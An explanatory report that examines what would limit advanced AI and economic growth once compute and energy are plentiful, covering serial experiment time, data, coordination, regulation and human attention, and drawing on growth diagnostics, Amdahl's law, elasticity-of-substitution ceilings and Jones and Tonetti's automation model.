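# What Limits Advanced AI Once Compute and Energy Are Plentiful

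## The question and its starting assumption

Discussion of what holds back artificial intelligence usually centres on two inputs, processing power and electricity. People now also ask what would limit advanced AI systems, and the science and economy that use them, if those two inputs became plentiful. The candidates include the time that experiments take, the supply of measurements from the physical world, the difficulty of coordinating many agents, official rules, and the hours people have for reading and checking. The remaining limits would affect how fast AI could change the world and how much chance people would have to catch mistakes along the way.

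A biology laboratory with an unlimited supply of AI researchers would still have to wait for its cells to grow. To find out how a line of human cells responds to a new compound, the researchers could read everything on the subject, design the experiment and write the analysis code in a morning, but a million more of them would not make the cells divide any faster. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, notes that many procedures in biology include a wait of days, sometimes weeks, with no obvious way to shorten it. The laboratory could grow a thousand cultures at once, which helps a good deal if the questions are independent. But if the design of each experiment depends on the result of the one before, the waits add up, and ten rounds at two weeks each take twenty weeks.

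### Compute, energy and AI agents

Compute is the processing power that developers use to train AI models, run experiments on them and operate them. Training means feeding a model very large amounts of data and adjusting its internal numbers until it performs well. Experiments are mostly smaller trials of new methods, which researchers run before using them in full training. Operating a model means having it answer users' questions and carry out their tasks. These uses compete for the same chips. In early December 2026 Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX develops the AI model Grok, was publicly looking for chips to rent for operating Grok. He wanted to use all the unleased capacity at SpaceX's own data centre, Colossus 2, for training, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026).

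Every calculation on a chip uses electricity, nearly all of which becomes heat that the data centre uses more power to remove. OpenAI's Sam Altman, in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), put the average ChatGPT query at about 0.34 watt-hours, roughly what an oven uses in a second. But the whole Stargate campus under construction in Abilene, Texas, will draw 1.2 gigawatts, which Gillett (2026), in *What's really slowing down the AI buildout*, equates to the peak load of 313,000 median American family homes.

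An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps without a person directing each one. This report is about very capable agents, like the system Amodei described. That system is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, takes on tasks lasting hours, days or weeks, and asks for clarification when it needs to. It has no body, but it can operate laboratory equipment through a computer. Its owners can run millions of copies, each working at perhaps ten to a hundred times human speed. Amodei called these copies together "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". The question is what would limit them once compute and energy are plentiful.

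### Supply in late 2026

Neither compute nor energy is plentiful today. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, took in $96.2 billion in one quarter of 2026, 106% more than a year earlier. Even so, *What Nvidia’s Massive Supply-Demand Gap Says About AI Mania* (Martin, 2026) reports that the company has indicated world production of its chips and systems could fall about $100 billion short of what customers need in 2027.

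More money does not close such a gap quickly, because larger orders take longer to fill. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that a laboratory can rent up to about $30 million worth of chips almost at once, but that buying up to $1 billion worth takes around half a year. A $3 billion data centre takes one to two years to build. Spending around $300 billion would require new chip factories, which take four to five years to build. Overall, each tenfold increase in compute adds roughly a year to the wait. These times are highly uncertain. For example, xAI, then Musk's AI company, built its first Colossus centre in 122 days.

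Getting electricity also involves long waits. American power projects that came online in 2025 took a median of five years from requesting a grid connection to operating commercially, Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *AI wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years to catch up*. Large power transformers, which reduce the voltage of long-distance lines to a level a building can use, take an average of 128 weeks from order to delivery, according to a survey cited in Global Data Center Hub's *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer* (2026). The building itself takes only about two years. Developers avoid some of these delays by generating power on site. In *US Grid Constraints*, Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026) expect on-site generation to supply well over half of new American data centres from 2028, and they note that the shortage of gas turbines was much easier to overcome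 than many had feared.

There are also signs of spare computing capacity. Contract rents for Nvidia's best chips fell 10% in November 2026, the first monthly fall on record for most contracts, according to figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis published by 凤凰网. *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*, in The Information, cites brokers who say some start-ups seem to have committed themselves to more servers than they can use. SemiAnalysis attributes the fall in rents to new supply and sees no weakening of demand. Musk replied that only small clusters, those with under about 5,000 chips and no fast connections between them, had become cheaper, while rents for large, fast ones were still rising steeply. He both buys and sells in this market, so he has a stake in what he says about it, but there could be a glut of small clusters and a shortage of large ones at the same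 time.

Factors other than compute and energy do much to keep compute scarce. Martucci (2026), in *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles*, lists shortages of skilled labour and equipment, along with local opposition. Anyone who assumes plentiful compute therefore also assumes that builders have already overcome delays, obtained permits and found the specialists they need.

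### What "plentiful" means

An input is plentiful when it is so cheap and available that one more unit would add little to the result in question. The same input can therefore be plentiful for one purpose and scarce for another, even at the same time and price. Compute may already be plentiful for the laboratory waiting on its cells, since another thousand chips would not speed up its result, but it is very scarce for a company that wants to train the largest model in the world.

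An input can get cheaper every year and still be scarce if demand grows faster than the price falls. Altman predicts that the cost of intelligence will fall until it is close to the cost of the electricity behind it, which is a claim about price rather than abundance. At 0.34 watt-hours a query, the 1.2 gigawatts of the Abilene site would cover about 3.5 billion queries an hour. Companies are still building many such sites because training larger models, running more experiments, and keeping agents at work for days all use far more compute than answering a question.

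Whether electricity is available also depends on place and time. Gillett argues that the United States has enough electricity for its data centres but has trouble delivering it to them. Electricity that cannot reach a data centre does not count as available here, even if it is cheap at the power station.

The assumption that compute and energy are plentiful is a strong one, but it is useful because it sets aside the two limits that now dominate the discussion and lets us look for others.

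### Where the question comes from

People have long asked what machines cannot speed up, but the current form of the question comes mainly from Amodei's October 2024 essay. In economics, the marginal return to labour, land or capital is the extra output gained by adding a little more of it. That return depends on what else is in short supply. In Amodei's example, an air force that has run out of planes gains nothing from extra pilots. He proposed asking the same about intelligence, including how much being smarter helps with a given task, over what period, and what runs short when intelligence is plentiful.

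He offered a list of five limits as a guess. The outside world moves at its own speed, so cells, animals, hardware and conversations with people all take time. Data may be missing. Particle physicists, for example, have too few accelerator results to choose between their many theories, and greater intelligence would not help them much, except perhaps to build a bigger accelerator sooner. Some systems are so complex or chaotic that no intelligence could predict them much further ahead than people can now. Humans impose constraints through laws, habits and governments. Finally, no intelligence can break the laws of physics.

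Amodei used the list to argue against both the view that superior intelligence would transform the world within days and the view that data and social factors already limit progress so much that more intelligence would add very little. He expected the limits to be severe at first and then to weaken as intelligence made it possible to work around them, for instance by developing cell experiments to learn what once required live animals.

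In 2024 he guessed that AI of the kind he described, once it exists, could raise the rate of major biological discoveries at least tenfold and deliver the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. He was very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one year but open to 1,000 years in 5 to 10, even though that is a faster average pace. This is because he pictured a fixed delay, set by a minimum number of rounds of experiment and equipment-building, with a great deal of parallel work on top. Such a delay could use up most of a single year but only a modest part of ten.

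Amodei's framework has held up better than the evidence for his tenfold figure. He observed that a small number of researchers make most of the important discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests skill more than luck. He added that many discoveries could have come years sooner. Biologists had known of CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. Both points are fair, but they draw on discoveries that succeeded, so they are weaker evidence about equally able people who got nowhere because a measurement did not exist. Amodei also called his predictions guesses, and he runs a company that sells AI.

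The premise of plenty comes from the other essay, in which Altman predicted in June 2025 that intelligence and energy would become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s. He called them the fundamental limiters on human progress, and said that with both (and good governance) we could in theory have anything else. He had in mind a loop in which people build the first million humanoid robots in the old way, and those robots then mine the minerals, drive the trucks and run the factories that produce more robots, chip plants and data centres.

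Amodei's list gives reason to doubt Altman's "anything else", and Altman did not quite hold to it himself. Later in the essay he wrote that "we will be limited by good ideas", though he had earlier counted ideas among the things that would be abundant. Perhaps he meant people's ideas about what is worth doing, a limit that chips and power stations would not remove. He also did not think that the abundance had arrived. In *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, an interview for the podcast Conversations with Tyler, he discussed why energy is the current constraint on building chips.

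### Five candidates and two settings

The limits worth studying are those that someone might be able to loosen, which excludes two on Amodei's list, physical law and chaos.

- Serial experiment time is the time that experiments must take in sequence, and that extra workers, machines or money cannot shorten.
- Physical-world data is information that one can obtain only by measuring, building or acting outside a computer.
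- Coordination bandwidth is how much information a group of people or AI agents can exchange and reconcile in order to act as one.
- Regulatory friction is delay or cost that comes from rules, permissions and official procedures.
- Human attention is the limited hours in which people can choose, read, check and approve.

The first two correspond closely to entries in Amodei's essay, and the last two split what he called constraints from humans. The essay has no separate entry for coordination. He assumed that millions of copies could work together the way human colleagues do, which is a large assumption about a group the size of a country.

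How much each of these matters depends on where the work happens. In AI research inside a data centre, for example, the experiments are run in software, so an agent can often start a trial, read the result and begin the next without anyone doing physical lab work. Compute runs both the AI researchers and their experiments, and whether such research could ever have enough of it is disputed. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, judges that additional AI labour has already roughly doubled the speed of this research without running into a shortage of compute, though he thinks one may still appear later.

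The other setting is science and the economy outside AI research, such as cell cultures, drug trials, factories and planning offices. Thinking is often a small part of the total time there, and compute could become plentiful, in the sense defined above, well before it does for AI research.

The two settings are connected. Laboratories and firms use the better models that come from the data centre, and the data centre gets its chips, transformers and power lines from the economy outside. A slow permit or a shortage of electricians can delay AI research too, but only after researchers have done what they can with the chips they have. To end this dependence, Altman's robots would first have to work in the outside economy, which is the slower of the two settings.

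## What it means for a constraint to bind

A slow permit, a shortage of electricians and a two-week wait for cells can all hold AI back, but knowing that an obstacle exists is not enough to know how much removing it would help. Economists measure that benefit with a shadow price, the extra output from one more unit of a resource. Suppose a biology laboratory has a thousand AI researchers and one incubator that is always full. A second incubator might double the experiments the laboratory finishes in a month, while another thousand researchers would add almost nothing. Incubators therefore have a high shadow price and researchers have one close to zero, whatever the laboratory paid for either.

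A constraint binds when loosening it would raise output now, while loosening the others would raise it little. *Growth Diagnostics* (Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco, 2005) applies this idea to poor countries, whose governments usually face many problems and can fix only a few. For each distortion in an economy, such as a tax or a badly working credit market, the paper's model calculates the welfare gain from reducing it slightly. This gain is zero where the constraint does not bind. The paper advises governments to start with the distortion that offers the largest gain, which is not necessarily the largest distortion. For instance, a country may tax foreign borrowing very heavily and still gain almost nothing from abolishing the tax if its firms see little worth investing in.

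A resource can be scarce without limiting growth. Brazil and El Salvador both saved little in the 1990s, but Hausmann and colleagues concluded that a lack of savings was limiting growth in Brazil and not in El Salvador. Brazil was paying real overnight interest of over 30% in 1998. El Salvador had some of the lowest interest rates in the region, and its banks were lending to firms in neighbouring countries because they had more money than domestic borrowers wanted. When remittances to El Salvador rose sharply, domestic saving fell by almost as much and investment hardly changed.

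The binding constraint can also change as an economy grows. The Dominican Republic grew very fast for more than a decade after modest reforms, until a banking crisis in 2002. The same paper treats the crisis as a sign that weak institutions, which had mattered less when the country was poorer, had begun to bind. Likewise, the constraint that limits AI once compute is plentiful may differ from the one that limits it ten years later.

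### Costs, delays and caps

People use "bottleneck" for several things with very different effects, and some of these are just costs. A company that can buy as much electricity as it wants at the market price will buy until the last unit earns only what it costs, so permission to buy more would be worth nothing to it. A higher price makes the company poorer and somewhat smaller, but it doesn't create a shortage.

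A fixed delay postpones every result by the same amount without reducing the number of results. If each new drug needs a two-year trial but any number of trials can run at once, the drugs arrive two years later but at the same rate. The delay does much more harm when each trial must wait for the previous one to finish, as in the cell experiments.

In a one-off slowdown, growth falls for a while and then returns to its old rate. If an economy that normally grows 10% a year doesn't grow for one year, it will always be about 9% smaller than it would have been, but it will go back to doubling about every seven years.

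Caps are more serious. Suppose every nuclear reactor needs its own inspector and the number of inspectors never changes. Then the level of output is capped, and no amount of money, steel or intelligence will produce more working reactors than there are inspectors. If the number of inspectors instead grows by 3% a year, the number of reactors can rise forever, but in the long run by no more than 3% a year. This cap on the growth rate is a level cap that rises each year.

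### Amdahl's law

The simplest formula for a cap comes from computing. Amdahl (1967), in *Validity of the Single Processor Approach to Achieving Large Scale Computing Capabilities*, argued against expecting too much from machines with many processors, because some parts of a job do not get faster when more processors join in. Let p be the share of the original time that goes to the part that can speed up, and k the number of times faster that part becomes. Then, for the whole job,

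speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

If a job takes 100 minutes and 90 minutes of the work becomes 100 times faster, that part shrinks to 0.9 minutes. The other 10 minutes are unchanged, so the whole job takes 10.9 minutes, which is about 9.2 times faster. Even if the 90 minutes shrank to nothing, the job would still take 10 minutes, so speeding up that part can never make the whole job more than 10 times faster.

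The shadow price has changed. At the start, a minute saved on any step was worth the same, but now the slow steps take up 92% of the time. Making the fast steps another ten times faster would raise the speedup only from 9.2 to 9.9, while halving the time the slow steps take would raise it to almost 17.

### How easily one input replaces another

In practice, people can often do more of the fast work so that they need less of the slow work, though Amdahl's law assumes they can't. An AI biologist, for example, might study old data more thoroughly and choose better experiments, and so need fewer of them. The elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma), measures how readily one input replaces another. If the price of one input rises by 1% relative to another, its users reduce the amount they use, relative to the other, by about σ%.

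Economists often build σ into a production function, a rule that turns amounts of inputs into an amount of output. The version in which σ never changes is the constant-elasticity production function:

Y = [s·X^ρ + (1 − s)·Z^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here Y is output, X is the scarce input and Z is everything else, in units that make all three equal to 1 today. The scarce input's cost share, s, is the fraction of today's total spending that goes on it.

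To find the ceiling, keep X at 1 and let Z grow without limit. If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so Z^ρ shrinks towards zero and the second term disappears. Output then approaches s^(1/ρ). Since 1/ρ equals σ/(σ − 1), this is the same as

ceiling = (1/s)^(σ/(1 − σ))

Suppose the scarce input accounts for a third of costs. At σ = 0.3 the exponent is about 0.43, so output can rise to only about 1.6 times its present level, even with unlimited amounts of everything else. At σ = 5/6 the exponent is 5 and the ceiling is 3^5, or 243 times the present level. The ceiling is so sensitive to σ in this range that rounding 5/6 to 0.83 lowers it to 214.

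| σ | Ceiling if s = 1/2 | Ceiling if s = 1/3 | Ceiling if s = 1/10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.35 | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| 0.7 | 5 | 13 | 215 |
| 5/6 | 32 | 243 | 100,000 |

Amdahl's law is the constant-elasticity function with σ = 0.5, where X and Z are the speeds of the slow and fast steps. If the slow step takes a tenth of the time, the ceiling on the overall speedup is 10, the same as in the table.

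Most arguments about the limits of AI are about which inputs are scarce. Counting more inputs as scarce raises s, their share of costs. If s goes from a third to a half, the ceiling falls from 1.6 to 1.35 at the low value of σ and from 243 to 32 at the high one. The choice of σ has a larger effect. At s = 1/3, the ceiling is about 150 times higher at the high value than at the low one. With σ at 0.3, the ceiling would reach 243 only if scarce inputs made up about one part in 370,000 of costs. So two people can agree on which inputs are scarce and still disagree about whether AI could raise output by half or multiply it by hundreds.

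Approaching a high ceiling may also require very large increases in the other inputs. With s = 1/3 and σ = 0.3, a tenfold increase in those inputs brings nearly all of the possible gain. With the same s and σ = 5/6, even a thousandfold increase multiplies output by only 32, far below the ceiling of 243.

When σ is 1, there is no ceiling, but a fixed input still slows growth. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, considers an economy in which computers never take over some essential physical work. In his example, this work and the work computers can do carry equal weight, so if compute grows by 20% a year while the human workforce and its productivity stay the same, output grows by about 10% a year.

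Nobody can observe σ for work that AI has not yet done, so economists estimate it from the past. To do this, they have to assume that AI will replace scarce inputs about as easily as earlier machines did. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, for example, calibrate a model to the history of automation.

### Work that society could leave undone

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, formally defines a bottleneck for an economy with ever more compute. Work is a bottleneck if, whenever output grows without limit, either the amount of that work or the value of one more unit of it also grows without limit. He calls all other work supplementary. The economy can keep growing while the amount of supplementary work stays fixed and the value of one more unit stays bounded. He suggests that bottlenecks include producing energy, advancing science, making decisions and keeping order, and that supplementary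 work includes literature, hospitality, customer support, judicial work and academic economics.

Live concerts are a useful test because society could stop holding them. Suppose they account for 1% of spending and the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 2, so other pleasures replace them fairly easily. If every concert stopped, output would fall by about 2%, and everything else could still grow forever. Concerts are therefore not a bottleneck in the everyday sense.

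Yet concerts count as a bottleneck under Restrepo's definition, because the value of one more concert rises without limit as the economy grows. In the constant-elasticity function, one more unit of an input X adds s·(Y/X)^(1/σ) to output Y, where s is the input's weight and σ is the elasticity of substitution. If σ is 2 and the economy grows 10,000-fold while the number of concerts stays the same, the value of one more concert rises 100-fold. This value also rises without limit at any other finite σ above 1. The label fits better when σ is 1 or below, because the economy then produces nothing without the input.

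The definition therefore covers both work without which growth stops and work that only becomes very expensive. To explain his examples of supplementary work, Restrepo uses a looser test of whether people would see a cut in supply as "an absolute crisis". This test is closer to what most people mean by a bottleneck, but its result depends on whom one asks. For example, Restrepo counts judges' work as supplementary, but someone who has waited two years for a court to rule on a power line may disagree.

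The choice of production function can determine whether any task is a bottleneck, before anyone looks at the tasks themselves. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, describe a function in which none is, because the value of an extra unit of any task has a finite maximum and growth in a single task is enough to make the whole economy grow. But they also give examples of possible bottlenecks. Materials such as rare earth minerals could limit growth however much work AI does, and in sport the human struggle is a large part of what spectators pay for.

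A shadow price measures the value of one more unit of a scarce input, whereas Restrepo's definition concerns the very long run. A task can therefore bind tightly for twenty years and still turn out to be supplementary in his sense.

### Looking for signs of a binding constraint

Shadow prices are hard to observe directly, so one has to look for their effects. Rodrik (2010), in *Diagnostics before Prescription*, recommends asking what signals an economy would show if a suspected constraint were the binding one. He says the evidence will rarely be decisive but can often narrow a long list of candidates to a short one. Santos and Hani (2021), in *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth*, set out four such signals, adapted from Hausmann, Klinger and Wagner (2008), *Doing Growth Diagnostics in Practice*. The signals were meant for countries, but each suggests a question about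 AI.

If a constraint binds, people should be willing to pay a high price for a little more of the scarce thing. By this test, schooling does not seem to be the binding constraint in Chiapas, the poorest state in Mexico. Workers there had on average 2.2 fewer years of schooling than workers elsewhere in the country, but they also earned 35.8% less than comparable workers with the same schooling elsewhere, and Santos and Hani found that differences in the quality of education did not explain the gap. If a lack of educated workers held Chiapas back, one would expect employers there to pay more for them. For AI, the same test compares what a laboratory would pay for another hour of an expert's attention or another week on a scarce instrument with what it would pay for another hour on a chip.

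Market prices do not always show how tightly a constraint binds. Subsidized electricity has a low price even where power cuts stop factories. Permit fees are even less informative, since they don't reflect what a company would pay to get a decision a year earlier. In such cases, analysts have to use the cost of the delay to estimate what easing the constraint is worth.

A constraint binds if output changes when the constraint does. In El Salvador, more money came in but investment did not rise, which suggests that a shortage of money was not the binding constraint. For AI, the test is whether more finished results follow when a regulator halves its approval time or a company doubles its stock of chips. These changes will rarely happen in isolation, because a company that buys many chips often hires many researchers in the same year.

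One sign that a constraint binds is that people pay to get round it, as data-centre developers do when they install gas turbines because a grid connection would take years. In AI research, the equivalent would be heavy spending on simulations that replace physical experiments, or on automatic checks that replace human ones, and code review at Anthropic is a natural place to look. Such spending proves that the constraint held someone back, but not that it still binds. If the workaround is cheap and works well, the constraint may no longer matter much.

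One sign that an input is a binding constraint is that those who need little of it do best. Hahn, in *Dani Rodrik on camels and economic growth*, quotes Hausmann's comparison with the Sahara, where camels thrive and hippopotamuses are scarce, which suggests that water limits animal life there. Similarly, if an input limits AI, AI should have advanced furthest in fields that use little of it. If AI does better in mathematics and software than in biology, that is some evidence that data from the physical world is a constraint in biology. But mathematicians also need no permits for their proofs and don't wait weeks for cells to grow, and a computer can often check their results. Regulation, serial time and human attention could therefore explain the difference nearly as well.

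Rodrik took the camels as a warning that asking successful firms about their problems can mislead, since they succeeded partly by needing little of what is scarce. Hahn was not fully persuaded, because an animal that copes well with drought still has good reason to worry about water. He suggested separating the constraints that slow existing firms from those that prevent new ones from appearing. A survey of today's leading AI companies could find the first kind but would probably miss many of the second. For example, it would not include a medical start-up that closed because it never got access to patient records.

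### When people redesign the work

The main objection to all these calculations is that methods change. When something becomes scarce, people look for ways to need less of it, and very capable AI might be unusually good at finding them.

Amdahl's law takes the job and its steps as given, so it doesn't account for redesigns that remove a slow step, or for the common case in which people use faster machines to attempt a larger job. Suppose a program runs for an hour on 100 processors, with 6 minutes of sequential steps and 54 minutes of work that all the processors share. One processor would need 6 + 5,400 minutes, so the 100 processors do this job about 90 times faster, even though a tenth of the hour still goes to the sequential steps. The figure of 9.2 is right for someone who needs the answer to a fixed problem sooner, such as a patient waiting for one particular drug. A company testing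 a thousand compounds at once is closer to the figure of 90, because it wants to get more done in the same hour.

The constant-elasticity function allows for some redesign, since σ measures how far people replace scarce inputs with plentiful ones. How much it allows for depends on the period over which σ was estimated. An estimate based on a few months of data leaves out most redesign, because rebuilding a factory or rewriting a procedure takes years. An estimate based on several decades of data already includes much human ingenuity, so adding a further allowance for ingenuity partly counts it twice.

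The function cannot represent a change in σ. If someone invents a cheap sensor that does most of what a scarce instrument did, the old value no longer applies. At s = 1/3, an increase in σ from 0.3 to 0.7 would raise the ceiling from 1.6 to 13. Amodei expects the limits to be severe at first and then weaken, which in these terms means that σ rises with time. He may well be right about the direction, but the ceiling depends on the size of the rise, and his essay gives no way to calculate it.

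When σ is 1 or less, the function also makes every input essential, because output falls to zero if any one is missing. That is reasonable for cells in cell biology but wrong for a weekly status meeting. Work with inputs that can be dropped needs a different function, such as the one Thompson and colleagues describe.

These are good reasons to distrust a ceiling projected thirty years ahead. The formula is a better guide over a year or two, because most laboratories, factories and procedures will be the same as now. Redesign also often replaces one shortage with another. For example, a laboratory that replaces cell cultures with a simulation will need measurements to check the simulation and someone to decide how far to trust it.

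Changes in demand can make a constraint tighter. Thompson and colleagues point out that as people grow richer, they spend more of their money on things like healthcare, education and entertainment. If AI makes manufactured goods and software very cheap but leaves nursing and teaching much as they are, a growing share of spending will go to the work that compute speeds up least.

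## What growth models say about the scarcest tasks

When some kinds of work become cheap and others don't, people spend more of their time and money on the work that stayed expensive. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. William Baumol observed in 1967 that industries whose productivity rises quickly, such as farming, often shrink as a share of the economy, while those that improve slowly, perhaps including many services, take up more of it.

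Suppose that people want one haircut with every meal, and that a haircut and a meal each take an hour of work. If a better oven halves the work in a meal, output per worker rises by a third. Halving it again adds a fifth, and halving it a third time adds only a ninth. If cooking keeps improving at this rate, nearly all workers end up cutting hair, and output per worker never reaches double its starting level because each haircut still takes an hour.

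Coey (2025) points out that slow growth of this kind is compatible with AI transforming large parts of the economy and with much higher living standards. The people in the example end up with nearly twice as many meals and haircuts.

Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, apply the cost disease to AI. They treat AI as the latest stage of automation, in which machines take over one task after another, and suggest that growth may depend less on what we do well than on what is "essential and yet hard to improve". They also consider explosive growth, in which the growth rate keeps rising until output in the model becomes infinite at a finite date. This can happen if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas. When machines make everything, including more machines, output can compound without more people. When machines also do all the research,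 having more machines leads to better machines, so the growth rate rises. An essential task that still needs people can limit either process.

### Jones and Tonetti's model

Two economists at Stanford, Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, fitted a model of this kind to American data going back to 1950. In their March draft, which they label preliminary, the constant-elasticity function combines the output of every task i into total output Y:

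Y = Z · [Σ αᵢ·Yᵢ^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Yᵢ = kᵢ·Kᵢ + ℓᵢ·Lᵢ

K is the capital (machines, software and buildings) that firms assign to a task, and L is the labour. One unit of capital produces k units of the task and one unit of labour produces ℓ. The weight α allows some tasks to matter more than others, and Z covers other sources of productivity, such as better quality.

Within a task, machines can replace people completely. A firm switches to machines once they cost less per unit of output than people do. If a machine costs $10 an hour and a worker $30, the firm switches once the machine does more than a third as much work in an hour.

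Jones and Tonetti set σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, below 1, so more of one task can't easily make up for a shortage of another. Every task is then a weak link, and any task that stays scarce caps total output. The list of tasks in their model never changes. Tilling a field by hand, with an ox or with a satellite-guided tractor counts as the same task done by different procedures.

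Jones and Tonetti base their choice of σ = 0.3 on studies of how easily firms replace labour with capital. One survey of these studies found an average of 0.3, and two more recent papers estimated 0.4–0.5 and 0.5–0.7. They argue that σ must be lower than these estimates because firms can replace labour with capital partly by automating more tasks, whereas σ measures only how well one task makes up for a shortage of another.

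They also look at the share of American business income that goes to computers. It fell from around 4.3% in the late 1990s to 3.0%, even though a chip today has about 50 million times more transistors than one from the 1970s. If computing easily replaced other inputs, its share should have risen as it got cheaper. This is good evidence that σ is below 1, but it doesn't distinguish 0.3 from 0.6.

### Asking ChatGPT about the past

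To apply the model, Jones and Tonetti needed to know how many tasks machines had taken over in each decade, so they used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool. ChatGPT first listed at least 100 tasks essential to an industry that people could in principle do and that existed in 1950 and still exist today. It then estimated, at roughly ten-year intervals, how far machines had taken over each task. The automated share is the simple average of these estimates across tasks.

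By this measure, machines did 33% of the tasks in American private business in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. Each year they took over about 1.7% of the tasks that people still did. In the computer industry, the figure was 4.2%.

Official statistics supplied the rest. Total factor productivity, which is output relative to the labour and capital that go into it, grew by 1.2% a year from 1950 to 2023. Jones and Tonetti divide this growth into two parts:

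productivity growth = baseline + capital's share of income × machines' lead

The baseline, which combines people's improvement at their tasks with all other sources of growth, is at most −0.1% a year. The machines' lead, which is how much faster machines improve at their tasks than people do at theirs, is at least 3.6 percentage points a year. Since capital earned about 35% of income, the lead accounts for essentially all the growth.

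Handing a task to a machine does not raise productivity at first, because the firm switches when the machine and the worker cost the same. The gain comes later, as the machine keeps improving in ways the worker would not have. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if machines had never moved beyond the tasks they did in 1950, the United States would have lost at least 87% of its productivity growth since then, even if machines had improved just as fast.

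These bounds rely on the assumption that machines tend to take over the tasks with higher than average labour costs. The authors defend it with Moravec's paradox, the observation that what is hard for people, such as complex mathematics, tends to be easy for machines, and the reverse. The bounds also rely on σ and on ChatGPT, so Jones and Tonetti varied both. For private business they found:

| | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.3, automation rate halved |
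|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline growth, % a year (at most) | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.9 | 1.1 |
| Machines' lead, points a year (at least) | 2.2 | 3.6 | 6.2 | 0.1 |
| Growth lost if automation had stopped in 1950 (at least) | 57% | 87% | 134% | not given |

A loss of 134% would mean that productivity would have fallen without further automation. The conclusion that automation mattered a great deal holds for every value of σ in the table, but it does not clearly hold in the last column. If ChatGPT overstated the pace of automation by a factor of two, the guaranteed lead of machines over people almost disappears, and nearly all past growth could have had other sources.

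Nobody knows how accurate ChatGPT's estimates are. In their January draft, Jones and Tonetti called them the key "weak link" in their results, and they plan to repeat the exercise many times to measure the error. Their published instructions may also need correcting, because the ones for motor vehicles ask ChatGPT to consider the fraction of farms that had automated each task.

### Unlimited productivity in part of the economy

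Jones and Tonetti use the ceiling formula to calculate how much richer everyone would be if compute and energy were so plentiful that machines became infinitely productive at certain tasks.

Software accounts for about 2% of American output. Unlimited software would raise total output by 2% if σ were 0.5, and by 0.9% if σ were 0.3. With σ at 0.3, if AI became infinitely productive at half of all paid work, output would rise by about 19%. That half is roughly the work done at a computer, and it makes up about a third of the economy. If machines became infinitely productive at 95% of all tasks, output would rise about 3.6 times.

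A later version of the work seems to use a lower σ. A critique from July 2026 quotes a value of 0.2, at which the same three changes would raise output by 0.5%, 11% and about 110%. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) cites an article Charles Jones published that summer, in which output rises 19% when AI replaces half of all inputs. For that change, the formula gives 19% at σ = 0.2 and 35% at σ = 0.3.

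The calculations hold the set of software tasks fixed, so free software never takes over work that people do now, and they assume that displaced workers stay idle. If AI took over the computer-based third of the economy and everyone who worked there moved to the remaining human tasks and was equally productive in them, the gain would be nearly 50% instead of 19%, with σ still at 0.3. Many accountants would be less productive as electricians, at least for some years, so the medium-term gain probably lies between these figures.

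### Two simulations of the future

To study these further changes, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. Firms and laboratories spend a fixed share of output on it, and the stock of ideas Q grows according to

dQ/dt = q·R^λ·Q^φ

where R is research spending and q is a constant. The authors set λ = 1 and φ = −2, values taken from earlier work on how ideas become harder to find. With these values, keeping the stock of ideas growing at the same percentage rate takes eight times as much research each time the stock doubles. New ideas make machines better at every task and people slightly better. Better machines take over more tasks, including tasks in research, and this produces more ideas.

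In the slower simulation, machines keep improving at the same pace as they have across private business since 1950. Growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would have been with constant growth.

In the faster simulation, all machines improve as quickly as the computer industry's did. Growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and nears 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless people must always do some essential tasks. No real economy can have infinite income, so the date only marks where the equations stop being usable. The simulation also starts in 2020, with growth at about twice the average US rate. A safer reading of the date is about forty years after the whole economy begins to behave like the computer industry, whenever that happens.

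Jones (2026) presented newer numbers in May, in the slides for *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. Growth on the slow path is only about a tenth of a percentage point higher throughout. Growth on the fast path, now called "Moore's Law Everywhere", reaches 13% by 2040.

### Why the last tasks decide the outcome

Each simulation has three variants. In one, machines eventually do everything. In another, people keep 3% of the tasks forever. In the baseline, the share of tasks left to people shrinks towards zero but never reaches it.

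In the baseline, growth depends on how quickly the number of remaining human tasks halves. When machines take over half of them, twice as many people are available for each remaining task, which doubles output there. Having fewer weak links adds another 35% at σ = 0.3. Together these effects multiply output per person by about 2.7, provided that capital's share of income stays roughly the same. If human tasks decline at the historical pace of 1.7% a year, a halving takes 41 years and output per person grows about 2.4% a year. At 4% a year, a halving takes 17 years. Growth accelerates if each halving takes less time than the one before, even though people still do essential tasks.

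If people keep 3% of the tasks permanently, the halvings stop. Growth then falls to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5% a year "via introspection". So a small group of tasks determines whether growth is unlimited or close to stagnation. In the slow simulation, though, the three variants look the same for the next 75 years. Balsinde (2026) reports that in the version of *Past Automation and Future AI* that Jones and Tonetti presented in February, infinite income was about two centuries away even with full automation.

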